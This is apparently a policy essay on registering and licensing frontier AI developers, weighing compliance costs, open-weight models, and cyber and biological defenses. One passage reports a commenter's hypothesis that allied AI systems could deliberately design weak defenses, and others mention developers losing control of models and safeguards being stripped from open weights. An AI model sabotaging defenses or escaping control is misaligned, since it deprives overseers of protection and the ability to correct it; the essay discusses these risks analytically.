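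Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. Hashim and colleagues report that Huang said he had been unaware of chips being diverted to China through Megaspeed. Representative Brian Mast accused him of "very willful blindness", and Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier statement that Nvidia had counted every chip it shipped to Megaspeed. Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that Huang maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls, and that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

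A registry like Belfield's would make such disputes easier to settle. Inspectors could choose 200 of a customer's serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If a tenth of the customer's chips were missing, the chance that all 200 would be present is less than one in a billion. Even if the customer's books were false, it would still have to produce the chips with those serial numbers.

Registering chips would not stop Chinese companies from legally renting them in other countries. It would also work best for new chips, because nobody recorded where many of the older ones went.

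### How much warning a register can give

Since an open-weight model will eventually match almost anything a licensed company builds, the useful question is how long that takes. Epoch AI has published several estimates of the delay:

| What Epoch compared | Estimated delay | Published |
|---|---|---|
| The best models and the best open-weight models | About 3 months on average | October 2025 |
| The best American and the best Chinese models | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | January 2026 |
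| The best models and open-weight models that run on one gaming graphics card | 6 to 12 months | August 2025 |

For the first two estimates, Epoch combined scores from many tests into a single scale of ability and measured the time between the release of a leading model and the release of the first rival to reach the same score. The three-month average is shorter partly because it also includes American open-weight models, such as Meta's. For the third estimate, Epoch compared scores on several separate tests.

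All three estimates predate the leading models of late 2026. Shen (2026) reported in July, in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, that models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 were rapidly closing the gap. As of December, the best open-weight models are Chinese and still some months behind the best American models.

These figures may understate the warning time a register could provide, because they count from a model's release. Suppose a developer first sees a dangerous hacking ability in a model in February and releases the model in May, and an open-weight model matches it in December. Epoch's method gives a delay of seven months, but officials who heard about the ability in February would have ten months' warning.

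Other problems make the figures too optimistic. A general score may not reflect the skill that matters, and a foreign laboratory could use distillation to catch up faster in hacking than in other skills. An open-weight model can also become dangerous before it matches the leading one, because a somewhat weaker model without safeguards may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that refuses to help.

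A licensing requirement might lengthen the delay by keeping a dangerous model off the market, because rivals need access to a model to distill it. It wouldn't stop them from making the same discovery themselves.

A register can tell officials when the delay before open-weight models catch up begins, though it doesn't create that delay. How soon officials find out depends heavily on the reporting deadline. New York's quarterly risk summaries could reach them almost three months after a company found a new ability. If open-weight models are three months behind, the warning could arrive at about the same time as a model with that ability that anyone can download. A duty to report dangerous test results within 72 hours would leave nearly the whole delay for fixing software, preparing hospitals and warning other governments.

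## Limiting the harm to competition and open models

Licensing requirements strict enough to stop a dangerous model could also keep new competitors out of the market. Critics of AI licensing have warned since 2023 about regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up favoring the companies it oversees.

### How a license can protect the companies it covers

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A developer needs roughly the same lawyers, documents and outside tests whether it has ten thousand customers or a billion. If these cost $2 million a year, they would take 0.004% of revenue at a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 10% at a startup with $20 million.

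Established companies also help write the standards. Ball explains that this can happen without corruption, because officials tend to defer to companies that understand the technology better than they do. A standard might, for example, require a testing method that one large company invented and already has the staff to use.

A license refusal also hurts a small company more than a large one. A large developer can keep selling its older models, while a startup with only one model may have to close.

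Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, made the best-known version of this criticism in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), less than two months after Altman asked the Senate for licensing. He argued that people inside licensed companies would have the full models, while everyone else would have only restricted services such as chatbots. The insiders could use the full models to build better ones, so their lead would grow. Anyone who wanted to compete would need permission from a licensing board, which Howard thought could become "the most powerful group in the world".

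In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, a post on their blog AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn that if thousands of apps depend on the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit them all. They also describe the lobbying for licenses as regulatory capture.

*The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) points out that the companies calling for licenses might benefit from them. The number of organizations lobbying on AI rose from 30 in 2017 to 158 in 2022. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from the venture capital firm a16z, makes a similar complaint about state AI bills, though a16z invests in startups and has its own interest in light rules.

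It isn't clear that large AI companies want licensing as a way to keep out competitors. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and Ball thinks technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules of that kind. But Anthropic has drafted a federal bill, and staff at three large companies helped write the 2023 paper that Howard was answering. Ball also worries that people in other industries, such as lawyers or doctors, could press a central regulator to require a licensed professional to review an AI model's work.

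Estimating what compliance would cost is more useful than examining companies' motives, because a rule can protect large companies from competition even if they opposed it, and can be a good rule even if they asked for it.

### What compliance costs

Supporters of licensing reply that a high compute threshold spares small companies. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations at about $100 million, which few small organizations could pay. Most AI startups don't train such models. Under New York's law, companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models aren't frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

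The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the most detailed estimate of compliance costs, based on the strictest draft then under negotiation. The table shows the sum of the analysis's figures for internal tests, outside tests and paperwork for one model.

| Training compute | Compliance cost | Total investment in the model | Compliance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €0.8 million | €61 million | 1.34% |
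| 10^25 | €1.0 million | €234 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €1.4 million | €2 billion | 0.07% |

The critics are right that the burden falls more heavily on small developers. A developer that uses a hundredth of the compute pays more than half as much for compliance, so its share is about 19 times as high, though still small.

The Future Society is an advocacy group that wanted stricter rules, so its estimate needs some checking. It made several cautious assumptions, such as San Francisco salaries and a failed first round of outside tests, but its investment figures include buying the chips outright. In the earlier example, renting enough chips for 10^26 operations cost $56 million. Compliance at about $1.5 million would be just under 3 percent of that.

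American estimates are similarly low. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, examined the Commerce Department's unfinished reporting rule of 2024. The department expected it to take companies 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours each for 15 companies. Three industry groups said this was far too low, and one technology executive put the cost at up to $815,500 a year per company. Rinehart warns that official paperwork estimates are notoriously unreliable, and government auditors found one that was too low by as much as $270 million.

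AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* reports several chatbots' estimates of the time needed to comply with an early version of the RAISE Act, which ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year. At $200 an hour, the highest estimate comes to $562,000, about 0.1 percent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer in New York. Chatbot estimates are weak evidence, but a cost ten times higher would still be only about 1 percent of that threshold.

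The cost of training already keeps most companies out of the market, and it is rising. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites projections that each leading model of late 2027 will cost $1 billion to $3 billion to train. Compliance would add very little to that cost.

The critics have a much stronger case against rules that reach ordinary AI companies. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some types of AI systems, which would be a fifth of the budget for a €2 million product. ControlAI's proposal to license companies that build applications on frontier models could therefore do real damage to competition. If only frontier developers needed a license, the paperwork alone probably wouldn't do much damage.

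### The cost of waiting

None of these estimates includes the cost of delay or refusal, which could be far larger. Suppose a startup has raised $500 million, spends $25 million a month and earns nothing until it releases its first model. During a six-month review, it would spend $150 million, or 30 percent of what it raised.

The risk of refusal also makes it harder to raise money. If a model costs $300 million to build and would bring in $400 million, investors would lose money on average once the chance of refusal exceeded 25 percent. A large company that submits six models a year can more easily survive one refusal.

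Medical devices offer some of the best evidence on how approvals affect new companies. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and companies generally need its full approval to sell a device in the riskiest class. That approval is much like a release license for an AI model.

In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Dora Stern compared the first company to seek FDA approval for a new type of high-risk device with the companies that followed. The first company waited about 7.2 months (34 percent) longer for approval, and small companies were less likely to go first. The delay had little to do with how new the technology was. Approvals became faster after the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device, which suggests that the delay came partly from uncertainty about what companies needed to prove. All frontier AI developers would face the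 same uncertainty when licensing began.

Another economist, Parker Rogers, studied what happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for some medical devices. *Regulating the Innovators* compared device types that the FDA had moved to a lower-risk class with similar types that it hadn't moved. More companies entered the markets with relaxed rules, and innovation increased most among small and inexperienced firms. Serious injuries and deaths from defective devices didn't measurably increase.

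This is good evidence that approval requirements keep small companies out, but much weaker evidence that AI models don't need approval, because the FDA relaxed its rules for devices it already understood fairly well. An AI regulator could likewise drop the requirement for a kind of model once years of use had shown that it was safe.

### Why open-weight models are a harder case

A release license would be hardest on developers that publish their weights. If a company keeps a model on its own servers, a regulator can approve it for a few users, order better filters or withdraw permission later, but these measures don't work once the weights are public.

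The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on filters to get a license. Ball notes that anyone who has the weights can remove a model's safeguards, often with very little computing power. The developer would have to show that the model was safe even after other people had fine-tuned it, and nobody knows how to prove that.

Suppose tests miss a dangerous ability in 1 percent of models, and each of these models causes $1 billion in damage per month while criminals can use it. If the model is an online service and the company withdraws it after one month, the expected damage is $10 million per approved model. If the weights are public and criminals find them useful for two years, the expected damage is $240 million. A regulator that applied the same limit on expected damage to both would refuse many open-weight releases that it would approve as online services. A licensing law could therefore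 end open-weight releases at the frontier even if it didn't mention them.

That would be a serious loss. Researchers can study a downloaded model's inner workings without the developer's permission, and a hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company. When Anthropic shut down Fable in June, its customers lost access that evening, whereas people running a downloaded model could have kept using it. Open weights also make it harder for a few companies to decide what AI will help people do.

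Howard argues that openness could also make people safer, because many independent experts could use the best models to find threats and build defenses. Howard compares this with open-source software, which runs much of the internet.

The comparison works best for computer security, where a small company's programmers can use an open-weight model to find and fix flaws in their own software. It works less well for biology, because a new vaccine usually takes much longer to make and distribute than a software fix. Also, users of open-source software can protect themselves by installing an update, but a criminal can keep the old, unsafe copy of an AI model.

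Both Howard and Guha and colleagues suggest controlling dangerous laboratories and equipment instead. Governments should do that whatever they decide about licenses, but it wouldn't prevent cyberattacks, which need no special equipment. Howard also argues that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does no harm until somebody uses it. But July's break-in at Hugging Face mostly involved an unreleased model, which is a good reason to think developers need rules even before their products reach customers.

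In 2025 Ball judged that the benefits of open-weight frontier models probably outweighed their added risks, but said this could change. A new model adds little risk if people can already download an equally capable one, so refusing to license it protects almost nobody and removes a competitor. The case for refusal is strong only when a model would give the public a dangerous ability that no open-weight model yet provides.

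Even then, a delay would often be better than a permanent ban. A regulator could let the developer sell online access immediately but make it wait six months to publish the weights, which would give software companies time to fix flaws. If a foreign laboratory published a comparable model sooner, the wait could end early. The developer would lose some users, but an open-ended American ban would mostly send those users to Chinese models. Six months might be far too short for an ability such as making a pandemic virus, so the regulator should be able to extend the wait.

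### Designs that would do less damage

Legislators have several ways to make a license easier on new companies, and each has a weakness.

| Design | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter duties for small companies | Lower fixed costs | A small company's model can be just as dangerous |
| Exemption for universities | Protects academic research | Doesn't help independent open-source groups |
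| Fees in proportion to revenue | Startups pay little | Doesn't shorten the wait |
| Automatic approval after a deadline | Limits the wait | May approve a model that nobody has checked |
| Registration instead of a license | No wait and no refusal | Can't stop a dangerous release |

New York and California already impose lighter duties on smaller developers. Lawmakers should use such tiers to reduce paperwork but not safety tests, since a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. The government could pay for a small company's tests instead. In the earlier staffing example, reviewing 60 models cost $24 million, or $400,000 per model, which is a modest amount to spend to keep a competitor in the market.

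New York exempts academic research, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The exemption makes little difference at the threshold of 10^26 operations, because few universities can afford that much computing, but it would matter more if the threshold fell. It would not cover a nonprofit that builds open-weight models outside a university.

Proportional fees are easy to arrange. In the earlier example of a $5 million register, ten developers each paid $500,000. If they split the cost in proportion to revenue instead, and their revenue totaled $600 billion, a company with $600 million would pay $5,000. Under American drug law, a company usually pays more than $4 million to apply to sell a new drug, but a small business can get the fee waived for its first application.

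Automatic approval, as in the 30-day rule suggested earlier, suits training better than release, and it should never apply to publishing weights. A safer rule for releases would give the agency 60 days to decide and explain its reasons in writing. If it missed the deadline, the developer could ask a court to order a decision.

The agency should also publish its criteria before it takes applications. Stern's results suggest that this could shorten the wait considerably, and it would make political favoritism easier to spot.

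Registration burdens new companies least, and it does not let officials refuse a competitor. Guha and colleagues think light registration of models would usefully complement incident reports by helping regulators identify other models that might have the same problem. A sensible compromise would require every frontier developer to register but require permission only for models that might add a serious new danger. Most new companies would then never need a license, because their first models would rarely be more dangerous than those already available.

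## Judging whether registration is enough when many developers compete

Even if every large company registers and the riskiest models need a license, some developers will stay secret, operate abroad or be too small to notice. Supporters of a light regime think a country can tolerate this if the leading developers behave responsibly and everyone else has good defenses.

### The argument for watching only the leaders

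The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Several developers have AI systems of similar strength, so if one of them fails, the others can help contain the damage.
2. Defenders, such as software companies and governments, have better AI than any criminal or terrorist group, and much more of it.
3. Defenders can detect attacks and repair the damage before it becomes a catastrophe.
4. The government therefore only has to know the leading developers and keep them from failing badly.

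The argument's first two premises owe a lot to Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) responds to a well-known scenario in which a superhuman AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. The scenario assumes that the leading AI gains enormous new powers while everyone else's defenses stay about where they are today, which Buterin finds implausible. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put air filters and virus sensors in buildings. On this view, defense is hopeless only if one developer gets far ahead of all the others.

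Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who called licensing infeasible, support the third premise in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, and they point out that malicious developers can ignore a licensing law. But they favor incident reporting, whistleblower protection and transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes AI. A register with reporting duties would fit these proposals quite well.

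Their 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, draws on the history of computer security. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download these tools. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because a company has deeper access to its own software than an outsider does.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a leading model gaining a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widely available. During this time, power companies could improve their security, and health agencies could stockpile masks and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. Governments can lengthen the buffer by slowing the spread of the ability or by seeing it coming sooner.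 A register that includes test results helps them see it coming, even if open-weight models follow within months.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had similarly argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling who has advanced AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

A company can fail badly by letting someone steal its best model or by losing control of it, and registering the company prevents neither. Even a registration regime therefore needs enforceable duties for the companies it covers, whether or not the law calls those duties a license.

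### Whether one developer could pull ahead

Several companies sell models of comparable strength in 2026, which supports the first premise. But outsiders can't compare the models that companies keep for internal use.

A small lead could also grow quickly. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies together made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. A developer with a three-month head start in automating its research could make two and a half years' worth of ordinary progress in that time.

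This would also make slow reporting nearly useless. By the time officials in New York read a quarterly risk summary, the developer might have a far stronger model than the one in the summary. A government relying on a balance among developers should therefore require them to report promptly when AI takes over most of their research, because the balance is most likely to break then.

### When one attacker is enough

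The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a more basic objection to the third premise in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Among billions of people, a few would destroy a city out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, and police couldn't watch everyone who owned a battery. Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual".

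The hypothesis is that some level of technology makes devastation extremely likely unless governments become far better at preventing crime and cooperating with one another. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting more than a decade.

A more destructive attack can threaten civilization even if it is harder to carry out. If five moderately skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, terrorism would become much worse, but most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could use that year to make a virus that kills billions, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years. Stopping 99 of 100 such groups wouldn't be enough if the last one succeeded.

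Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way, and warned in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018) against relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom's general remedy would be extreme, including constant surveillance of everyone. For biology he also suggests narrower measures, such as licensing amateur experiments and having a few closely watched companies make DNA to order.

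Hendrycks and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI. They would let a technology spread freely if it favors defenders, but restrict it if it favors attackers and could cause a catastrophe, so they would restrict AI that can help make biological weapons or attack power grids. Their example of a willing attacker is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. A similar group might cause far more harm with an AI model as a tutor.

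Hendrycks and colleagues propose a plan much stricter than a register of developers. Anyone selling advanced AI chips would need a license that named the buyer, and officials would visit data centers to check that the chips were still there. The chips could shut down if they detected that they had crossed a border without permission. Companies would have to protect dangerous models from terrorists and disloyal employees, though Hendrycks and colleagues consider it unrealistic to keep out the most capable governments.

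Toner objects that this can't work indefinitely, because a given AI ability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce. She compares it to a world in which making a bomb takes less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, they would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land. A chip-tracking system would likewise become more intrusive and less effective every year. Kapoor and Narayanan add that a single breakthrough in cheap training could undo a policy that relied on keeping models scarce.

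These objections are convincing, but they don't reduce the danger. If restrictions fail after two years and defenses take ten years to build, there are eight years with neither in place. Toner acknowledges this and says very fast progress or several new threats at once could overwhelm a strategy of adaptation. Toner's argument also doesn't cover AI systems that escape human control.

### How small chances add up

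A simple model shows how much the outcome depends on the number of dangerous developers and the quality of defenses. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose 20 unregistered actors each have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that a particular actor doesn't cause one is 0.999, so the chance that none of the 20 does is 0.999 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.98. That leaves a 2 percent chance of at least one catastrophe. Over ten years there are 200 such chances, and the risk is 18 percent. The general formula is:

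chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − p × (1 − d))^(n × t)

Here *p* is each actor's yearly chance without defenses, *d* is the share of attacks that defenses stop, *n* is the number of actors and *t* is the number of years.

| Unregistered actors | Attacks that defenses stop | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | 2% | 18% |
| 20 | 9 in 10 | 0.2% | 2% |
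| 2,000 | 9 in 10 | 18% | 86% |
| 2,000 | 99 in 100 | 2% | 18% |
| 2,000 | 999 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 2% |

With 20 actors, defenses that stop nine attacks in ten reduce the ten-year risk to 2 percent, the best result under the light regime. If cheap training then increases the number of actors to 2,000, the same defenses leave an 18 percent risk *every year*. Defenses would have to stop 999 attacks in 1,000 to bring the ten-year risk back to 2 percent.

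Finding unregistered developers reduces the risk, but improving defenses reduces it more. If officials found and stopped half of the 2,000 actors, the yearly risk would fall from 18 percent to about 10 percent. Improving defenses from 90 to 99 percent effective would cut it to 2 percent, even if officials found none of the actors.

A license might hold the number at 20 for one more year by keeping a dangerous model off the market. The risk in that year would be 0.2 percent instead of 18 percent. But if defenders did nothing with the extra year, the 18 percent risk would begin a year later. In this model, delay has a lasting benefit only if people use it to improve defenses, which is Toner's point.

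The formula assumes that one actor's attack doesn't change the chance that another will attack. But real attackers copy one another, and Bostrom expects one successful attack to inspire others. The formula also treats all actors and all years as equally dangerous. But a terrorist group that has already hired a virologist deserves far more of an investigator's time than a hobbyist with a large computer.

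It also matters whether defenses fail independently. Stopping "nine attacks in ten" could mean that each attack has its own one-in-ten chance of getting through, or that there is a 10 percent chance the defenses share a hidden flaw that lets every attack through. With 2,000 actors, the yearly risk of at least one catastrophe is about 18 percent in the first case and about 9 percent in the second. But if the shared flaw exists, the expected number of catastrophes is two a year until somebody fixes it.

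### When the leading systems fail together

Under the first premise, several developers back one another up, which works only if their systems have different weaknesses. Suppose five companies each use an AI system to look for signs of an attack, and each system misses one attack in five. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss only one attack in 3,125. Now suppose that 2 percent of attacks exploit a weakness that all five share. Then at least one attack in 50 gets past all five, more than 60 times as many as when their mistakes were independent.

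Leading models could share weaknesses because their developers use similar methods and train on much of the same text, and because some models learn from the outputs of others. In the 2000s, worms spread quickly through computers running Microsoft Windows because so many machines had the same flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor cite these worms in warning about many apps sharing one model. But having more developers doesn't reduce this risk much if their models are nearly the same.

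A worse possibility is that the systems fail together on purpose. In the LessWrong discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a commenter objected that all the best AIs in the scenario Buterin was answering belong to one alliance. People would depend on those AIs to design their defenses, and the AIs could deliberately design poor ones. This objection is weaker for today's models, which people can check against one another and against older software. It would be much stronger if engineers could no longer understand the defenses AI built for them.

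A register could help with ordinary flaws that models share. When someone discovers a new way around one model's safeguards, officials could ask every registered developer to try it on their own models within a few days and report the result. Over time, these reports would also show how often the leading models fail together, a rate the light regime depends on.

### Who is ahead in computer security

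The best 2026 figures on attack and defense come from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic's selected partners have used Mythos since April to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports some flaws to open-source projects itself and lists those flaws in a public ledger.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a review by a security company, counted 37,966 findings in the ledger in early November. Anthropic had marked 217 of them as fixed. Since September, it had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

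Not all of these findings are real or separate flaws. In the ledger, 1,654 are marked as duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419. The developers of curl, a widely used data transfer program, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. According to VulnCheck, Anthropic had made only 7,349 of the findings public. The 217 fixes equal about 3 percent of that total.

The true number of fixes is probably much higher. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's criticism against Anthropic's figures and found that only part of it held up. The ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and quietly fix. These companies have large security teams, so they may be fixing flaws much faster than the volunteers who maintain many open-source projects.

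Attackers haven't yet made much use of the software flaws AI finds. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalog of flaws to Anthropic and knew of attacks using only two of them. In July, Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, quoted a VulnCheck researcher who thought AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them. These counts miss attacks that nobody noticed, and one flaw in a power company's control system could matter more than a thousand in unimportant programs. Still, they are good evidence that attackers haven't already won.

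Defenders can't leave repairs to AI, at least not to the models of mid-2026. For *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write fixes for six serious flaws. They counted a fix as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change what the program did. Both models rarely managed this. Some fixes blocked one line of attack and left others open, while others passed the tests without removing the cause. Newer models may well do better, and the researchers work for 1Password, a security company. Still, their advice to have a skilled engineer check each fix is sensible, and that checking will keep repair slower than discovery for a while.

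Even a perfect software patch protects only the people who install it. Browsers like Chrome update automatically, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that power and water systems can run old software for years or decades. Some can't shut down for an update, and sometimes the company that wrote the software no longer exists. An attacker who made thousands of smart thermostats switch on and off together could overload transformers that take years to replace.

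Buterin expects that software developers will eventually use AI to find nearly all serious bugs before they release a program. That is plausible for new software and would strongly favor defenders. But hospitals will still be using today's software when criminals can download models as good at hacking as Mythos. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers could have the advantage for a time, and they list schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems at real risk.

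The 2026 evidence therefore supports the second premise better than the third. Defenders have the best tools for finding flaws, but not enough people to fix them. Paying engineers to fix the backlog of flaws would probably improve security more this year than requiring developers to provide more information on New York's registration form.

### Why biology is harder to defend

Vaccines take much longer than software fixes to reach people, and the virus replicates in the meantime. Hendrycks and colleagues also note that many viruses have no cure, and that some AI models without safeguards already beat experts on many virology tests.

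Buterin would rely mainly on measures that work before anyone has identified the virus. He guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, rapid testing, so that infected people know to stay home, by a factor of 3, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction. If each infected person would otherwise infect 15 others, roughly as with measles, they would instead infect 0.83 on average, and the outbreak would die out.

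The result depends heavily on how widely people adopt these measures. If they cut transmission only fivefold, each infected person infects three others, and a single case leads to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection alone. Most buildings don't have such filters today. Buterin accepts that some of these defenses may be unrealistic on a short schedule, and that a biological attack by an advanced AI would be extremely dangerous even with them.

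An attacker also needs more than instructions. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that materials and equipment are hard to get, and that some laboratory skills are hard to learn from text. They want DNA manufacturers to screen orders better, and trusted experts to be paid to look for gaps in the screening. This would help against any attacker, whichever model gave the advice, and governments should do it at once. But screening has to work at nearly every supplier, since an attacker needs only one that doesn't check.

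The case for licensing is strongest for biology. If one successful attack could kill millions and defenses are years away, even a few months' delay is worth having, provided that governments use those months to build them.

### Matching the rules to the threat

The table applies these arguments to the five kinds of developer. "Registration" includes duties to report incidents and test results.

| Main threat | Known, complies | Known, cuts corners | Unregistered | Foreign, out of reach | Covert |
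|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that defenders can detect and repair | Registration suffices | Registration suffices if fines are large | Registration suffices if officials check cloud records | Neither helps, but defenses cope | Neither helps, but defenses cope |
| One catastrophic attack with a model that is expensive to train | License adds tests and security | License adds inspections | License helps if chip sellers ask for it | Neither helps | Licensed companies' security makes theft harder |
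| One catastrophic attack with a model that is cheap to train | License adds a short delay | License adds a short delay | Neither helps | Neither helps | Neither helps |
| A developer losing control of its own model | License helps if it covers internal use | License helps if inspectors check internal use | License helps if chip sellers ask for it | Neither helps | Neither helps |
| A flaw that the leading models share | Registration speeds up warnings | License can force a fix | Neither helps | Neither helps | Neither helps |

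Hacking well-maintained software already closely resembles the first row. An attack on an old power grid could belong in the second or third, depending on how good a model the attacker needs. Biological weapons will move from the second row to the third as training gets cheaper, so a license is most useful before that happens.

Where neither registration nor licensing helps, governments need policies that don't depend on finding the developer. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin suggests making the owners of equipment legally responsible if an AI hijacks it and causes a catastrophe. A utility would then have a strong reason to install fixes, even if nobody found out who trained the model. This liability would be harsh for a small hospital that couldn't have known about a flaw, but reasonable for a large company that ignored an available fix for six months.

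In case liability isn't enough, Buterin also proposes a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military, approved their continued use each week. This could slow foreign or secret projects that domestic licensing wouldn't cover, but governments would have to agree on it and have it built into the chips years beforehand. He worries that governments would exempt their own armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

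A government that starts with registration should decide in advance which test results would lead it to impose stricter rules. One trigger could be a trial in which untrained people, helped by an AI model, complete most of the laboratory steps needed to make a dangerous virus. If the model's weights were still private, officials could require a license before anyone published them. If anyone could already download the model, the government should instead spend money on DNA screening, air filters and vaccines.
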